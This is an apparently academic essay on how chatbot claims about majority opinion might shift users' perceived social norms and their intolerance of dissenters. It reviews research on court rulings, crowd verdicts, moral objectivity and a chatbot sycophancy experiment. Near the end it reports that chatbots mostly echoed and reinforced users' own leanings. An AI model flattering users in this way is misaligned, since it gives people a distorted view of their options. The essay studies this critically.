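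The evidence for the explanation is indirect, however. People who had heard about the leak on social media estimated public support for abortion to be 3 points higher than others did, but their own support was 11 points higher. The false consensus effect alone could produce such a difference. Clark and colleagues also first asked about perceived norms after the leak, so their surveys missed the public's first reaction. The Behavioral Scientist article partly fills this gap by reporting that perceived support for legal abortion also rose after the leak in a separate group of 3,000 people.

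Respondents revised their beliefs about how many Americans wanted abortion to be legal, but not about how many were morally opposed to it. People's beliefs about what others think society should permit can therefore change without a change in their beliefs about what others think is wrong. These questions did not measure tolerance, but the result suggests that claims about an issue and claims about dissenters could affect a user's beliefs separately.

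People can also change their beliefs about what others approve of without changing their beliefs about what others do. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study by Paluck of a film meant to encourage people to report corruption. The film appeared to change how angry viewers thought their community was about corruption. Viewers did not come to believe that more people were reporting it, even where reporting had increased, because people kept their reports private. Estrangement is often private too, so a user who learns from a chatbot that most people would accept estrangement may still believe that it is rare.

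### Showing people how a crowd has judged

Courts rule on questions that people have argued about for decades, but users often ask chatbots about much smaller matters, such as a quarrel over a wedding invitation. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this situation in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They showed people how a crowd had judged a dilemma, but not the crowd's reasons.

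Chen and colleagues took 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster had not told a partner about being a millionaire. The posts had received 54,827 verdicts in total, with at least 50 on each. The researchers deliberately chose many divisive cases, so in 105 of the 135 dilemmas the minority view received between 30 and 50 percent of the verdicts.

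The 2,159 participants, mostly from the United States, South Africa and Britain, each judged two dilemmas. They read the story, decided whether the poster was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Most of them then saw information about the forum's verdicts, in the form of 100 small human figures with a percentage and a short description. Chance decided which kind of information they got:

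- how divided the forum was, meaning what share of users agreed and disagreed with the participant;
- how certain each side was, meaning what share of the comments on that side sounded sure (a language model had rated the comments);
- both;
- neither, in which case they picked a topic label for the dilemma instead.

Finally, participants gave their verdict and rated their confidence again. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept their verdict and became more confident.

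| What participants saw | Switched verdict | Weakened, including switches | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 3.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 6.6% | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided the forum was | 8.9% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The percentages in the last two columns have different bases, so a higher strengthening rate doesn't mean that the displays strengthened more judgments than they weakened. The weakening rate is based on all 4,318 judgments, because any judgment can weaken. The strengthening rate is based on only 1,924, because it leaves out judgments that participants already held with the highest possible confidence.

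Counting only the judgments with room to move either way reverses the result in the row for how divided the forum was. Of all 1,072 judgments, 170 weakened and 126 strengthened. Of the 487 with room to move either way, 84 weakened and the same 126 strengthened. Seeing how a crowd has judged seems to make some confident people less sure and to reassure many who have doubts.

Either way, most judgments did not change. Even when participants saw how divided the forum was, 72.4 percent kept the same verdict and the same level of confidence. Some were firm about this, including one who wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

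### Finding oneself in the minority

The effect depended heavily on whether the forum agreed with the participant. Among participants who saw only how divided the forum was, 27.3 percent of judgments weakened when most of the forum disagreed, compared with 7.9 percent when most agreed. In a statistical model that adjusted for participants' initial confidence and several personal traits, each extra ten percentage points of disagreement multiplied the odds that a judgment would weaken by about 1.6.

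What participants saw was assigned at random, but whether they were in the minority depended on their own first verdict. People who reach an unusual verdict may be more likely to change it whatever they see. About 41 percent of the judgments in the divided-forum condition were minority ones, and random assignment should have produced a similar share in the control group. Even if every judgment that weakened in the control group was a minority one, only about 13 percent of the minority judgments there would have weakened. The display therefore probably accounts for at least half of the 27.3 percent.

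Certainty also mattered. When participants saw only how certain each side was, 18.5 percent of judgments weakened if the other side was more certain, and 5.3 percent if it was not. When they saw both kinds of information, the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect, but judgments still weakened less when their own side was more certain. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist pressure, but may also keep people from correcting mistaken judgments.

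The minority's figures only weakly support this suggestion. Adding information about certainty reduced the minority's weakening rate from 27.3 percent to 18.1 percent when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. But the rate also fell to 20.3 percent when their own side was less certain, and the difference between the two reduced rates was not statistically significant. Perhaps a busier display simply makes the headcount less striking.

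These results seem to conflict with the surveys about the Supreme Court, in which people's own opinions hardly moved. The likeliest reason is that the questions were so different. Most Americans had held an opinion on abortion for years, and many tied it to their religion or party. Chen and colleagues' participants had formed their opinion about a stranger's quarrel a minute earlier. More confident participants were less likely to weaken, as Deutsch and Gerard would have expected. Someone who has agonised for a year about a parent would probably move less than a participant who had just read the story, although judgments about family members did weaken more often than those about friends. (That comparison was exploratory and used small, uneven groups.)

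Unlike Tankard and Paluck, Chen and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate what people in general thought, before or after the display, so we don't know whether anyone took the forum's users as typical. At least one participant objected that Reddit was unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues also did not ask what participants thought of people who disagreed with them. The participant who switched to the majority view might have become more critical of people who still disagreed with it, or kinder to them after remembering their own disagreement a minute earlier.

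Participants who are told that 55 percent of users blame the poster learn which side is larger, but also that 45 percent don't blame the poster. One participant whose judgment weakened wrote that the almost even split had left them a little uncertain either way. A chatbot that says "most people would blame you" conveys only which side is larger. This might put more pressure on the minority and give the majority less reason for doubt than a percentage would, but Chen and colleagues did not test a majority claim without a figure.

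### An institution, a poll or an adviser

We could learn more about chatbots from these studies if we knew whether users treat a chatbot like an institution, a poll or a single adviser, because we would expect different effects in each case.

If a chatbot resembles an institution, its verdict could change what users think society believes, even if it doesn't mention anyone else's views. Their own opinions would change more slowly, at least on questions they had settled long ago. Judging by Dobbs, the verdict would not change what users think society believes where they could see the public rejecting it. Few people would see the public reject a chatbot's view on estrangement, because its answers are private and don't prompt protests.

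The privacy of chatbot conversations may also weaken the effect. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that people respond more to information about norms when it is public than when they receive it privately. People who hear about a court ruling know that others have heard about it too, but a chatbot's user doesn't know whether anyone else has received the same answer.

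The same model predicts that perceived norms shift more when statistics about what people *believe others* find appropriate change than when statistics about what people find appropriate themselves change by the same amount. If that is right, a chatbot that passed on people's mistaken impressions of one another's opinions could influence perceived norms more than one that reported their real opinions. This prediction comes from the model's assumptions, not from an experiment with users.

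If a chatbot's answer works like a poll, a bare verdict should not change perceived norms, because it contains no information about other people. A claim such as "70 percent would disapprove" should change them. It should also change the judgments of some users, mainly those who find themselves in the minority on a question they haven't thought about much. Chen and colleagues' experiment is the best guide here, but their participants knew where the figures came from and had committed to a verdict beforehand. Many chatbot users haven't committed to a verdict, which might make them easier to sway, and don't know the source of the figures, which might make them more sceptical.

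How long users believe such a claim would depend on whether they can check it. Prentice and Paluck point to reports that some utility companies send customers, comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. These reports reduce consumption, and part of the reduction persists after the reports stop. Prentice and Paluck think the reports work because hardly anyone can see how much energy the neighbours use. Opinions about estrangement are easier to find out, since people can ask a friend, but most rarely do. Users could go on believing a chatbot's claim for a long time simply because the subject never comes up.

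A single adviser, like the friend called George, gives one opinion out of millions. If users see a chatbot this way, its opinion should barely change their estimate of what most people believe, though its reasons may well persuade them about the question itself. Agreement among several chatbots might then change that estimate more, as agreement among several friends would.

An adviser can also make claims about what other people think. Prentice and Paluck mention a finding that statements about what people in general think have more influence when they come from distant acquaintances than from close friends and family. A close friend presumably knows the same people we do, while an acquaintance may bring news from outside. By that logic, a chatbot might be more believable about "most people" than a close friend is, because it is outside the user's social circle and was trained on text written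 by millions of strangers.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having a chatbot give users a verdict without mentioning other people, then asking them what percentage of the public would agree. A large shift in their estimates towards the verdict would support the comparison with an institution, while a very small shift would support the comparison with a poll or an adviser. To distinguish the poll from the adviser, researchers could add a claim about what most people think and vary whether the chatbot gives its source.

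## How perceived agreement relates to intolerance of dissenters

Suppose a chatbot persuades a user that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to cut off an elderly parent. That belief could turn the user against the cousin. When nearly everyone agrees about a question, it starts to seem to have a correct answer. If it does, the cousin must be mistaken. Her mistake is hard to put down to bad luck if everyone else can see the answer, so the user may decide that she is selfish.

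Psychologists have shown by experiment that people who perceive more agreement about a moral question are more inclined to think it has a correct answer. The evidence that this makes them less tolerant of dissenters is weaker and comes mostly from surveys. Neither effect is automatic. Nearly everyone likes chocolate, but we don't think the few who dislike it are wrong, and we don't think badly of someone who gets a capital city wrong.

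### Can both people be right?

Perceived moral objectivity is the degree to which a person thinks a moral question has one correct answer. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, measured it by asking people about disagreement, because they thought that asking directly whether a moral question is objective would be too ambiguous.

Fifty Princeton undergraduates rated how far they agreed with 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and facts. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The researchers then picked statements on which each student had a strong view, and told the student that somebody else had disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken. *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs*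 (Goodwin and Darley, 2009) explains that anyone who thinks a question has an objective answer must say that at least one of two people who disagree about it is wrong.

Hardly any students said they might be the one who was mistaken. Yet a person can believe a question has a correct answer without believing they have found it. A user could think there is a fact about whether estrangement is wrong, and that the cousin may understand it better than they do. If more people thought this way, perceived objectivity would threaten tolerance much less.

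The answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question. Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, tried three versions on people they recruited online:

- **Version A** began with two people from the same culture who disagree about whether something is okay. Participants who said that one was right and the other wrong then considered two people from different cultures and, if they gave the same answer, two people in worlds where God wills different things. Only those who gave this answer all three times counted as treating the question as objective.
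- **Version B** left out the question about God and simplified the answers.
- **Version C** began with two people who agree, although they come from cultures with opposite views, and then moved on to two people who disagree.

The table shows what percentage of participants treated each question as objective.

| Statement concerns | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling children on the internet | 62 | 81 | 51 |
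| Discriminating by gender or race | 45 | 73 | 43 |
| Stealing from a large employer | 39 | 70 | 42 |
| Cheating on a partner | 28 | 42 | 37 |
| Refusing to help people in need | 22 | 41 | 36 |
| Helping terminally ill patients die | 18 | 29 | 22 |
| The chemical formula of water | 60 | 84 | 43 |

Only 43 percent of participants who answered version C treated the formula of water as an objective matter. Wright and Pölzler suggest that some people reject objective truth about everything, but this can't explain why the share nearly doubled in version B. Many participants probably found the questions confusing. The percentages therefore mean little on their own, but the six moral issues rank in the same order in all three versions, so the comparisons between issues look more trustworthy.

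Some people think that the majority in each culture decides what is right there. Wright and Pölzler did not count them as treating morality as objective. But for such a person, if most people in their culture condemn estrangement, then estrangement is wrong there and the cousin is mistaken. A claim that most people hold a view could therefore make dissenters look mistaken even to users who don't believe in objective moral truth.

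### Why agreement looks like evidence

The main experimental evidence on consensus comes from Goodwin and Darley's later paper, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012). They found that people were more likely to treat a moral belief as objective if they thought many others shared it. According to *Signaling (in)tolerance*, by Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), this held even after adjusting for how strongly people agreed with the belief themselves. Goodwin and Darley also changed how much agreement people perceived, and those who perceived more agreement saw the belief as more objective. So perceived consensus seems to be a cause of perceived objectivity.

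Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), also led people to perceive more consensus and found that this made them more objectivist. They explain this as an inference in which people take widespread agreement as a sign that there is one truth, and widespread disagreement as a sign that there isn't. They allow that some questions are so obviously matters of perspective, or so obviously universal, that no amount of agreement would change people's minds.

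A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the inference can be reasonable. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which each person has a 90 percent chance of finding. Ten people will then all agree about 35 percent of the time. Now suppose it has no correct answer, and each person is equally likely to give either of two answers. Ten people will then all agree only about 0.2 percent of the time. Complete agreement is therefore nearly 180 times as likely if there is a correct answer. A six-to-four split, by contrast, is about 36 times as likely if there is no correct answer.

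"Most people think it is wrong" is true of both groups of ten, the nearly unanimous one and the narrowly divided one. A user who imagines near-unanimity has reason to think that the question has a correct answer, while one who imagines a narrow majority has reason to doubt it. This reasoning assumes that the ten people made up their minds separately. If they all took their answer from the same preacher or the same chatbot, their agreement would be very little evidence that a correct answer exists.

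Goodwin and Darley found that people treat beliefs about bad acts as more objective than beliefs about good ones. If the same is true of claims about what most people think, telling users that "most people think it's wrong to cut off a parent" could affect their view of a cousin who has done so more than telling them that "most people admire those who keep in touch".

### From objectivity to dislike

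Goodwin and Darley also asked how people regard someone who disagrees with them. When participants saw the disputed claim as objective, they judged that person to be less moral and found it harder to imagine interacting with them, according to the summary in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, 2014). Moss and colleagues add that perceived objectivity went with greater discomfort about the dissenter, beyond what the strength of participants' own agreement would predict. These findings are correlations, unlike the effect of consensus on objectivity. People may feel uncomfortable with a dissenter because they think the question has one right answer, or their discomfort may lead them to insist that it has one.

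Heiphetz and Young (2016), in *Can only one person be right?*, compared beliefs that nearly everyone shares with beliefs that people dispute, among children aged four to six and adults. For a widely shared belief, participants in the third study considered whether Noah, who envied Oliver's blond hair, should pull it as hard as he could or tell Oliver how much he liked it. For a disputed belief, they considered whether Violet should steal medicine for her sick mother. Participants gave their own view, heard about two characters who gave opposite answers, said whether only one of them could be right, and chose the one they liked more.

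When the belief was widely shared, both adults and children were much more likely to say that only one character could be right, by 1.75 standard deviations among adults and 0.70 among children. Both groups were also more likely to prefer the character who agreed with them, by about 0.6 standard deviations in each group.

The findings so far fit the idea that agreement makes a question look objective, which leads people to dislike dissenters. But Heiphetz and Young found no consistent relationship between thinking that only one character could be right and preferring the character who agreed with the participant. Adults were less likely than children to say that only one could be right, yet they more strongly preferred the character who agreed with them. Adults evidently dislike some people for their moral views even while accepting that those people may be right.

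In their second study, Heiphetz and Young also tried to change perceived objectivity by asking 110 of the participants, before the main task, a question meant to make them think of morality as either objective or relative. The question had no significant effect. A single question may be too weak to change how anyone thinks about morality, and the groups were small, but this direct test still failed to show that perceived objectivity causes people to prefer those who agree with them.

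The stories about shared and disputed beliefs also differ in more than how many people agree. Someone who thinks Noah should pull Oliver's hair approves of hurting a child out of jealousy. Most of us would dislike that person even if half the country agreed with them.

### Three surveys of consensus, objectivity and intolerance

Wright and Pölzler come closest to testing the whole sequence, because they measured perceived consensus, objectivity and intolerance in the same people. They wanted to answer philosophers who argue that we should give up moral judgment because it makes us intolerant. Their three surveys had 159, 251 and 100 participants.

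The first survey covered 15 issues. Twelve were behaviours, from selling children on the internet to getting tattoos, and three were factual claims, such as that the earth is flat. Participants classified each as a personal choice, a social convention, a moral issue or a scientific fact. To measure perceived consensus, Wright and Pölzler asked how many people in the participant's own community would agree with them, on a six-point scale from almost nobody to almost everyone. They also asked how strongly participants agreed or disagreed that the behaviour was okay, and took answers near either end of the scale as a sign of strong conviction.

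Some of the questions about tolerance asked whether participants would be friends with someone who disagreed with them, have a friendly discussion with that person, or seriously consider the opposite view. Others asked whether they would publicly shame or personally shun someone who engaged in the behaviour, and whether they would consider that person bad. Wright and Pölzler averaged the answers into a single intolerance score.

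Participants were more intolerant about issues they considered both moral and objective than about issues they considered matters of convention. When they considered an issue moral but not objective, they were no more intolerant than they were about conventions.

Wright and Pölzler then fitted a statistical model in which perceived consensus leads to objectivity, objectivity leads to conviction, and all three lead to intolerance. The table gives the strength of each link. For example, a value of 0.23 means people one standard deviation higher on the first measure tended to be 0.23 standard deviations higher on the second.

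| Link | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus to objectivity | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Objectivity to conviction | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Conviction to intolerance | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Consensus directly to intolerance | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Objectivity directly to intolerance | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Conviction had by far the strongest link with intolerance. In the first survey, objectivity was no longer significantly linked with intolerance once the model included conviction and consensus. In the second survey, it still was, so conviction and consensus explained only part of the link between objectivity and intolerance.

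We can estimate how much of the link between consensus and intolerance runs through objectivity by multiplying the values along each route. In the first survey, the route through objectivity and then conviction comes to 0.23 × 0.47 × 0.58, or about 0.06. The route through objectivity alone adds 0.23 × 0.12, or about 0.03. The direct link is 0.16, so objectivity accounts for only about a third of the total. The second survey gives almost the same share.

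If the model is right, most of the link between consensus and intolerance has little to do with whether people think the question has a correct answer. Wright and Pölzler suggest that when a community agrees, anyone who dissents looks like an outsider. A user who hears that nearly everyone condemns estrangement might turn against the cousin because she seems not to belong, without deciding that she is mistaken.

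The intolerance score has two weaknesses as a measure of how people treat dissenters. First, several questions were about people who engage in the behaviour, and someone can defend a behaviour without engaging in it. Second, the list included acts such as selling children, which nobody should tolerate. A high score on that issue is reasonable, so a link between perceived consensus and intolerance is not always bad.

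In the third survey, Wright and Pölzler added a questionnaire on humility. Humbler people were less intolerant (a correlation of −0.32) and less willing to shame or shun people even over issues they saw as objective. This fits the earlier point that a person can think a question has a correct answer and still doubt that they have found it. Humility had no significant correlation with perceived consensus, so humble people did not think that fewer others agreed with them.

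Perceived objectivity may also matter among real political opponents. Viciana, Hannikainen and Gaitán Torres (2019), in *The dual nature of partisan prejudice*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,051 Spanish voters on issues such as abortion. They asked whether two people who disagreed could both be right, and how voters felt about supporters of their least-liked party. Prejudice was linked both to how much moral disagreement voters perceived and to their beliefs about the nature of that disagreement, even after the researchers adjusted for party loyalty. It was more strongly linked to how extreme voters' own views were (0.24) than to how extreme the other side's views seemed (0.14). As in Wright and Pölzler's surveys, the strength of people's own views mattered a great deal. However, prejudice against a party is not a direct measure of intolerance.

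### Which causes which

Wright and Pölzler measured all their variables at the same time, so the direction of each link in their model is an assumption. They tried several other models and report that this one fit the data best, but some models with different causes fit equally well.

In the model, perceived consensus leads people to see a question as objective, which in turn strengthens their conviction. For the first survey, these two links predict a correlation between consensus and conviction of 0.23 × 0.47, or about 0.11. The predicted correlation would be the same if strong conviction led people to see a question as objective, and this led them to assume that others agree. With these two links reversed and the rest unchanged, the model fits the data exactly as well, so we could not tell the two versions apart even with a larger survey of the same kind.

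The reverse is quite plausible, because the false consensus effect may be stronger in people with strong convictions. Intolerance could also come before consensus. Someone who stops speaking to every relative who defends the cousin will soon have a circle in which almost everyone agrees, and will be correct when they report that consensus in a survey.

The same pattern could arise from differences in which issues participants considered moral. Wright and Pölzler based their analysis on whichever issues each participant put in that category. A participant who counted only the worst acts, such as selling children, would probably report more consensus, objectivity, conviction and intolerance than one who also counted pornography and eating meat. The four measures would then be correlated even if none of them affected the others.

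Experiments suggest that influence runs in both directions. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, list experiments in which perceived consensus made people see morality as more objective, and one in which a stronger desire to punish wrongdoers had the same effect. Moss and colleagues cite another in which manipulating tolerance between groups reduced perceived objectivity. Pölzler and Wright argue that objectivity and intolerance reinforce each other.

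If they are right, the effect of a chatbot's majority claim may depend on what the user already feels. A user who is angry with the cousin may take "most people think it's wrong" as proof that the matter is beyond dispute. A user who is fond of her may accept the same claim and still think the question has more than one reasonable answer.

### Objectivity as a signal

Moss and colleagues offer a different explanation of why perceived agreement, objectivity and intolerance are correlated. They propose that people who call a moral question objective are signalling that they won't tolerate disagreement about it, while people who call it relative are signalling that they will. When most people share your view, signalling intolerance pleases many people and offends few. People may therefore be more likely to call a question objective when they think most others agree with them, even if they infer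 nothing from the agreement.

This works only if other people pick up the signal, and they do. In one study, 200 participants rated two people who had supposedly answered a survey. One, an objectivist, had said that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. The other, a relativist, had said that each person can be correct by their own standards. Participants rated the relativist as more tolerant, more open-minded and of better character, and the objectivist as more serious about morality.

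Moss and colleagues then asked 440 participants to judge people who agreed or disagreed with them on issues drawn from a list of 44. Participants always saw the relativist as more tolerant. They also thought better of the relativist's character among people who disagreed with them, but slightly better of the objectivist's among people who agreed.

The result for people who disagree suggests that the cousin can influence how others see her. If she says that estrangement was right for her but that she understands why others would choose differently, a user who disapproves will probably judge her less harshly than if she says anyone in her place should do the same.

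People also seem to understand these signals. Moss and colleagues asked 352 people which answer would make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. Participants chose the relativist answer more often for someone who disagreed. When the audience disagreed, 67 percent said it was more important to look tolerant than committed to their values, compared with 21 percent when the audience agreed.

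The last study by Moss and colleagues tested whether people adjust their views to make a good impression. The researchers told one group of the 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed with them would see their answers and evaluate them. They told a second group the same about someone who disagreed, and told a control group nothing about being evaluated. All three groups were about equally likely to call the question relative. The researchers suspect that participants didn't care what an anonymous stranger would think. That is reasonable, but the result leaves the theory without direct evidence that people adjust their views to an audience.

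Moss and colleagues designed this last study to exclude perceived consensus. They told participants that half of them would see a response from someone who agreed and half from someone who disagreed, so that nobody would treat the response they saw as evidence of what most people thought. The null result therefore doesn't count against the idea that people infer objectivity from consensus.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about chatbots. If people infer objectivity from agreement, a majority claim could make a user judge the cousin more harshly during a private chat. If people are signalling instead, the chat should have little effect, because no ally or opponent is present. The effect would appear later, when the user talks to relatives who seem to share the majority view. But the difference is not clear-cut. Moss and colleagues think the signals can be sincere, and that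 people may respond to what they believe society in general thinks even when nobody is watching.

### Can a secure majority afford to be tolerant?

One could argue that perceived agreement should make people more tolerant. A majority of 95 percent has little to fear from the other 5 percent, who are unlikely to change the law or win over many of the majority's children. People in a majority of 55 percent have more reason to fight because they might be outnumbered in a few years. By this argument, a user who learns that nearly everyone condemns estrangement would have little reason to worry about one cousin who doesn't.

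In all three of Wright and Pölzler's surveys, by contrast, people who perceived more consensus were more intolerant. The direct link was similar each time, at 0.16, 0.22 and 0.20. Wright and Pölzler warn that intolerance can easily grow in small groups whose members all think alike. Heiphetz and Young's participants likewise had a stronger preference for people who agreed with them when the belief was widely shared. Moss and colleagues found that people think better of allies who take a hard line. If so, members of a large majority have a reason to be strict even when the minority is harmless.

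But none of these researchers measured how secure people felt. Wright and Pölzler asked about agreement within the participant's own community, and a community can be united without being secure. For example, members of a strict congregation in a secular city may think that almost everyone in their community agrees with them but that the rest of the city is against them. They would score high on consensus, but their intolerance might come from feeling outnumbered.

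The second survey randomly assigned participants to version B of the objectivity question, which mentioned only disagreements, or version C, which began with an agreement. Those who read version B were more intolerant, as we might expect if reminders of conflict make people defensive. But this result doesn't clearly support the argument about security. The same participants thought that slightly more people in their community agreed with them, so they don't seem to have felt outnumbered. The versions also differed in other ways, and neither gave any information about how many people held each view.

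The argument about security may hold for only some kinds of tolerance. A user who thinks almost nobody approves of estrangement has less reason to want a law against it, or to argue with the cousin whenever it comes up. But that belief gives the user no reason to think better of her, and may give a reason to think worse. A large majority might therefore allow dissenters their rights while looking down on them. Wright and Pölzler could have missed this difference because they averaged answers to questions about friendship, shaming and character.

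A better test would keep the issue the same and change only the size of the majority. Researchers could randomly tell participants that 55, 75 or 95 percent of people share their view of estrangement, and then ask separately about the dissenter's character, about friendship and about rights. If agreement makes dissenters look mistaken or deviant, intolerance should rise with the percentage. If security matters more, intolerance should be highest at 55 percent and fall as the majority grows. The test could also include a group that hears only "most people agree with you", as chatbot users often do. These participants would have to guess the size of the majority, so the sentence might make some of them more tolerant and others less.

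## Whether chatbots change users' estimates of other people's views

Users may not believe a chatbot that tells them nearly everyone condemns estrangement. If they don't, the claim won't make the question seem more settled or people who disagree seem more unusual. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a chatbot makes such a claim and users then estimate how many people hold the view in question, although researchers have used chatbots to correct people's beliefs about political opponents.

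*Tailored to you* (2026) asked about norms. After the study, participants were more willing than before to say it is acceptable for people to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot. But these answers express the participants' own approval, and someone who comes to approve of befriending a chatbot may still think that most people find it odd.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They mainly tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning, but they also paid participants to estimate what other people had chosen.

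### Ten decisions and a question about other people

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, participants had three dollars and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled whatever participants sent, but there was a 10 percent chance that none of it would arrive. Participants first said which way they were leaning, in this case towards sending either a substantial amount or little to nothing. Then, at random, they went straight to the decision, discussed it with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or discussed it with a chatbot that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

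After deciding, participants estimated what share of the others had exceeded some threshold, such as sending more than $1.50. The researchers picked one of each participant's estimates at random and paid 25 cents if it was within five percentage points of the actual share.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent participants' opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading products of September 2026, and all raised more supporting points than opposing ones. They then asked 249 researchers what effect a sycophantic chatbot would have. About 82 percent expected it to drive people with opposite leanings further apart, but the ordinary chatbot brought them closer together.

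The table compares participants who leaned towards a higher choice with those who leaned towards a lower one. The figures are in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between tasks and between participants.

| | Gap without a chat | Change after the ordinary chat | Change after the more sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants chose | 1.09 | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
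| How sure they were that the higher side was right | 0.85 | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| How many others they thought had chosen high | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The gap of 0.57 in the last row is a false consensus effect, and the ordinary chat reduced it by about a fifth. Without the adjustments, the reduction is only 0.07 and no longer clearly significant. This finding is therefore less secure than the one about choices, which is almost the same with or without the adjustments.

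The more sycophantic chatbot made participants with opposite leanings more confident in their own views. It had no detectable effect on how many people they thought agreed with them, though the margin of error allows for a change of up to about 0.08 in either direction. The added confidence could still affect tolerance, because in Wright and Pölzler's surveys conviction was much more strongly linked to intolerance than perceived consensus was.

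### Did the chat tell them about other people?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants treated the ordinary chat as informative about what others would choose. In some tasks, the chat could well have been informative. For example, in one task three strangers decided how much to pay into a shared fund, and the chatbot sometimes mentioned that the others might not contribute much.

But the estimates could have changed even if the chat contained nothing about other people, because participants made their final choice before giving their estimates. Suppose someone leans towards sending $2, talks to the chatbot, and sends $1 instead. If people tend to assume that others choose as they do, this person will now think small amounts are more common.

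The size of the effect fits this explanation. If estimates only follow choices, a chat should shrink both gaps in the same proportion. The ordinary chat shrank the gap in choices by 19 percent (0.207 out of 1.093) and the gap in estimates by 20 percent (0.112 out of 0.567). Without the adjustments, the gap in choices shrank by 21 percent and the gap in estimates by 12 percent, so there is even less reason to attribute the change in estimates to information about other people.

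Participants may still have learned something about others. The calculation assumes that when a person's choice changes, their estimate of others' choices shifts by as much as estimates differ between people who choose differently. But generous people may think generosity is common partly because they have generous friends, and a three-minute conversation with a chatbot doesn't change who their friends are. If so, changed choices would explain less of the effect than the calculation suggests. Researchers could separate the explanations by having a chatbot discuss only the merits of a choice with some participants, and only what other people tend to choose with the rest.

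A user who made up their mind about the cousin years ago might still come to believe that most people would disagree with them, if chats provide information about other people. If the user's estimates of others' views only follow their own judgment, those estimates probably won't change.

People's estimates can also converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose 80 percent of participants sent more than $1.50, but those who leaned towards generosity guessed 60 percent and the rest guessed 40. If a chat moved everyone's guess to 50, the gap would vanish, but the generous group would be further from the truth and the average guess would be just as wrong as before.

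Most of the tasks were economic, such as forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money between savings and shares. Only eight involved a moral or social trade-off, for example how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. In these eight, the ordinary chat narrowed the gap in choices by 0.07, compared with 0.16 in the others. The 0.07 did not differ significantly from zero or from the 0.16. For yes-or-no decisions, these figures use participants' certainty. None of the tasks asked participants to judge another person's conduct. The estimates also concerned what others had done (a descriptive norm), whereas a user who asks about estrangement wants to know what others approve of.

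### One's own view as a sample of one

Someone who knows nothing else about a group has good reason to treat their own view as evidence about it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989, and Krueger and Clement (1994) set out the calculation behind it in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. An ideal user could therefore still show some false consensus effect.

If a large urn holds red and blue chips, every mixture of the two colours is equally likely, and k of the n chips you draw are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives one half before any draw, two thirds after a single blue chip, and one third after a single red one. A student who has agreed to wear a sandwich board and has no other information should therefore estimate that 67 percent of students would agree, and one who has refused should estimate 33 percent. The students in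 the experiment by Ross and colleagues said 62 and 33 percent on average, so by this standard they reasoned rather well.

Most users know a little more than that about other people. A beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), can describe such a belief. It works like a tally of *a* people who hold a view and *b* people who don't, and the estimated share who hold it is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose a user thinks estrangement from a parent is wrong and starts from Beta(2, 2), an estimate that 50 percent of people agree. Counting the user's own view adds one to *a*, which gives Beta(3, 2), or 60 percent.

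Now a chatbot says that 70 percent of people think estrangement is wrong. If the user gives this claim the weight of a poll of ten people, they add seven to the first number and three to the second, which gives Beta(10, 5), or 67 percent. But if the chatbot repeats whatever its users think, its answer contains no information about anyone else, and the estimate should have stayed at 60 percent.

The table adds a second user, who accepts estrangement and so starts with a Beta(2, 3) prior. It shows the share of people each user should expect to condemn estrangement.

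| What the users hear | User who condemns estrangement | User who accepts it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both hear that 70 percent condemn it | 67% | 60% | 7 points |
| Each hears that 70 percent share their own view, and believes it | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Each hears the same, but recognises an echo | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Real information about other people's views brings the two users' estimates closer together, while a chatbot that echoes each user's own view pushes them apart if the users believe it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap narrowed after the ordinary chat and stayed about the same after the more sycophantic one, so there was no sign that participants mistook the chatbot's agreement with them for agreement among people in general. They may have recognised that the chatbot was echoing them, or it may have said too little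 about other people for them to make that mistake.

The change in a user's estimate depends largely on how much weight the user gives the claim. A user who treats it like a poll of a thousand people will end up at 70 percent from either starting point, while one who treats it like a remark from a single acquaintance will go from 60 percent to 62.

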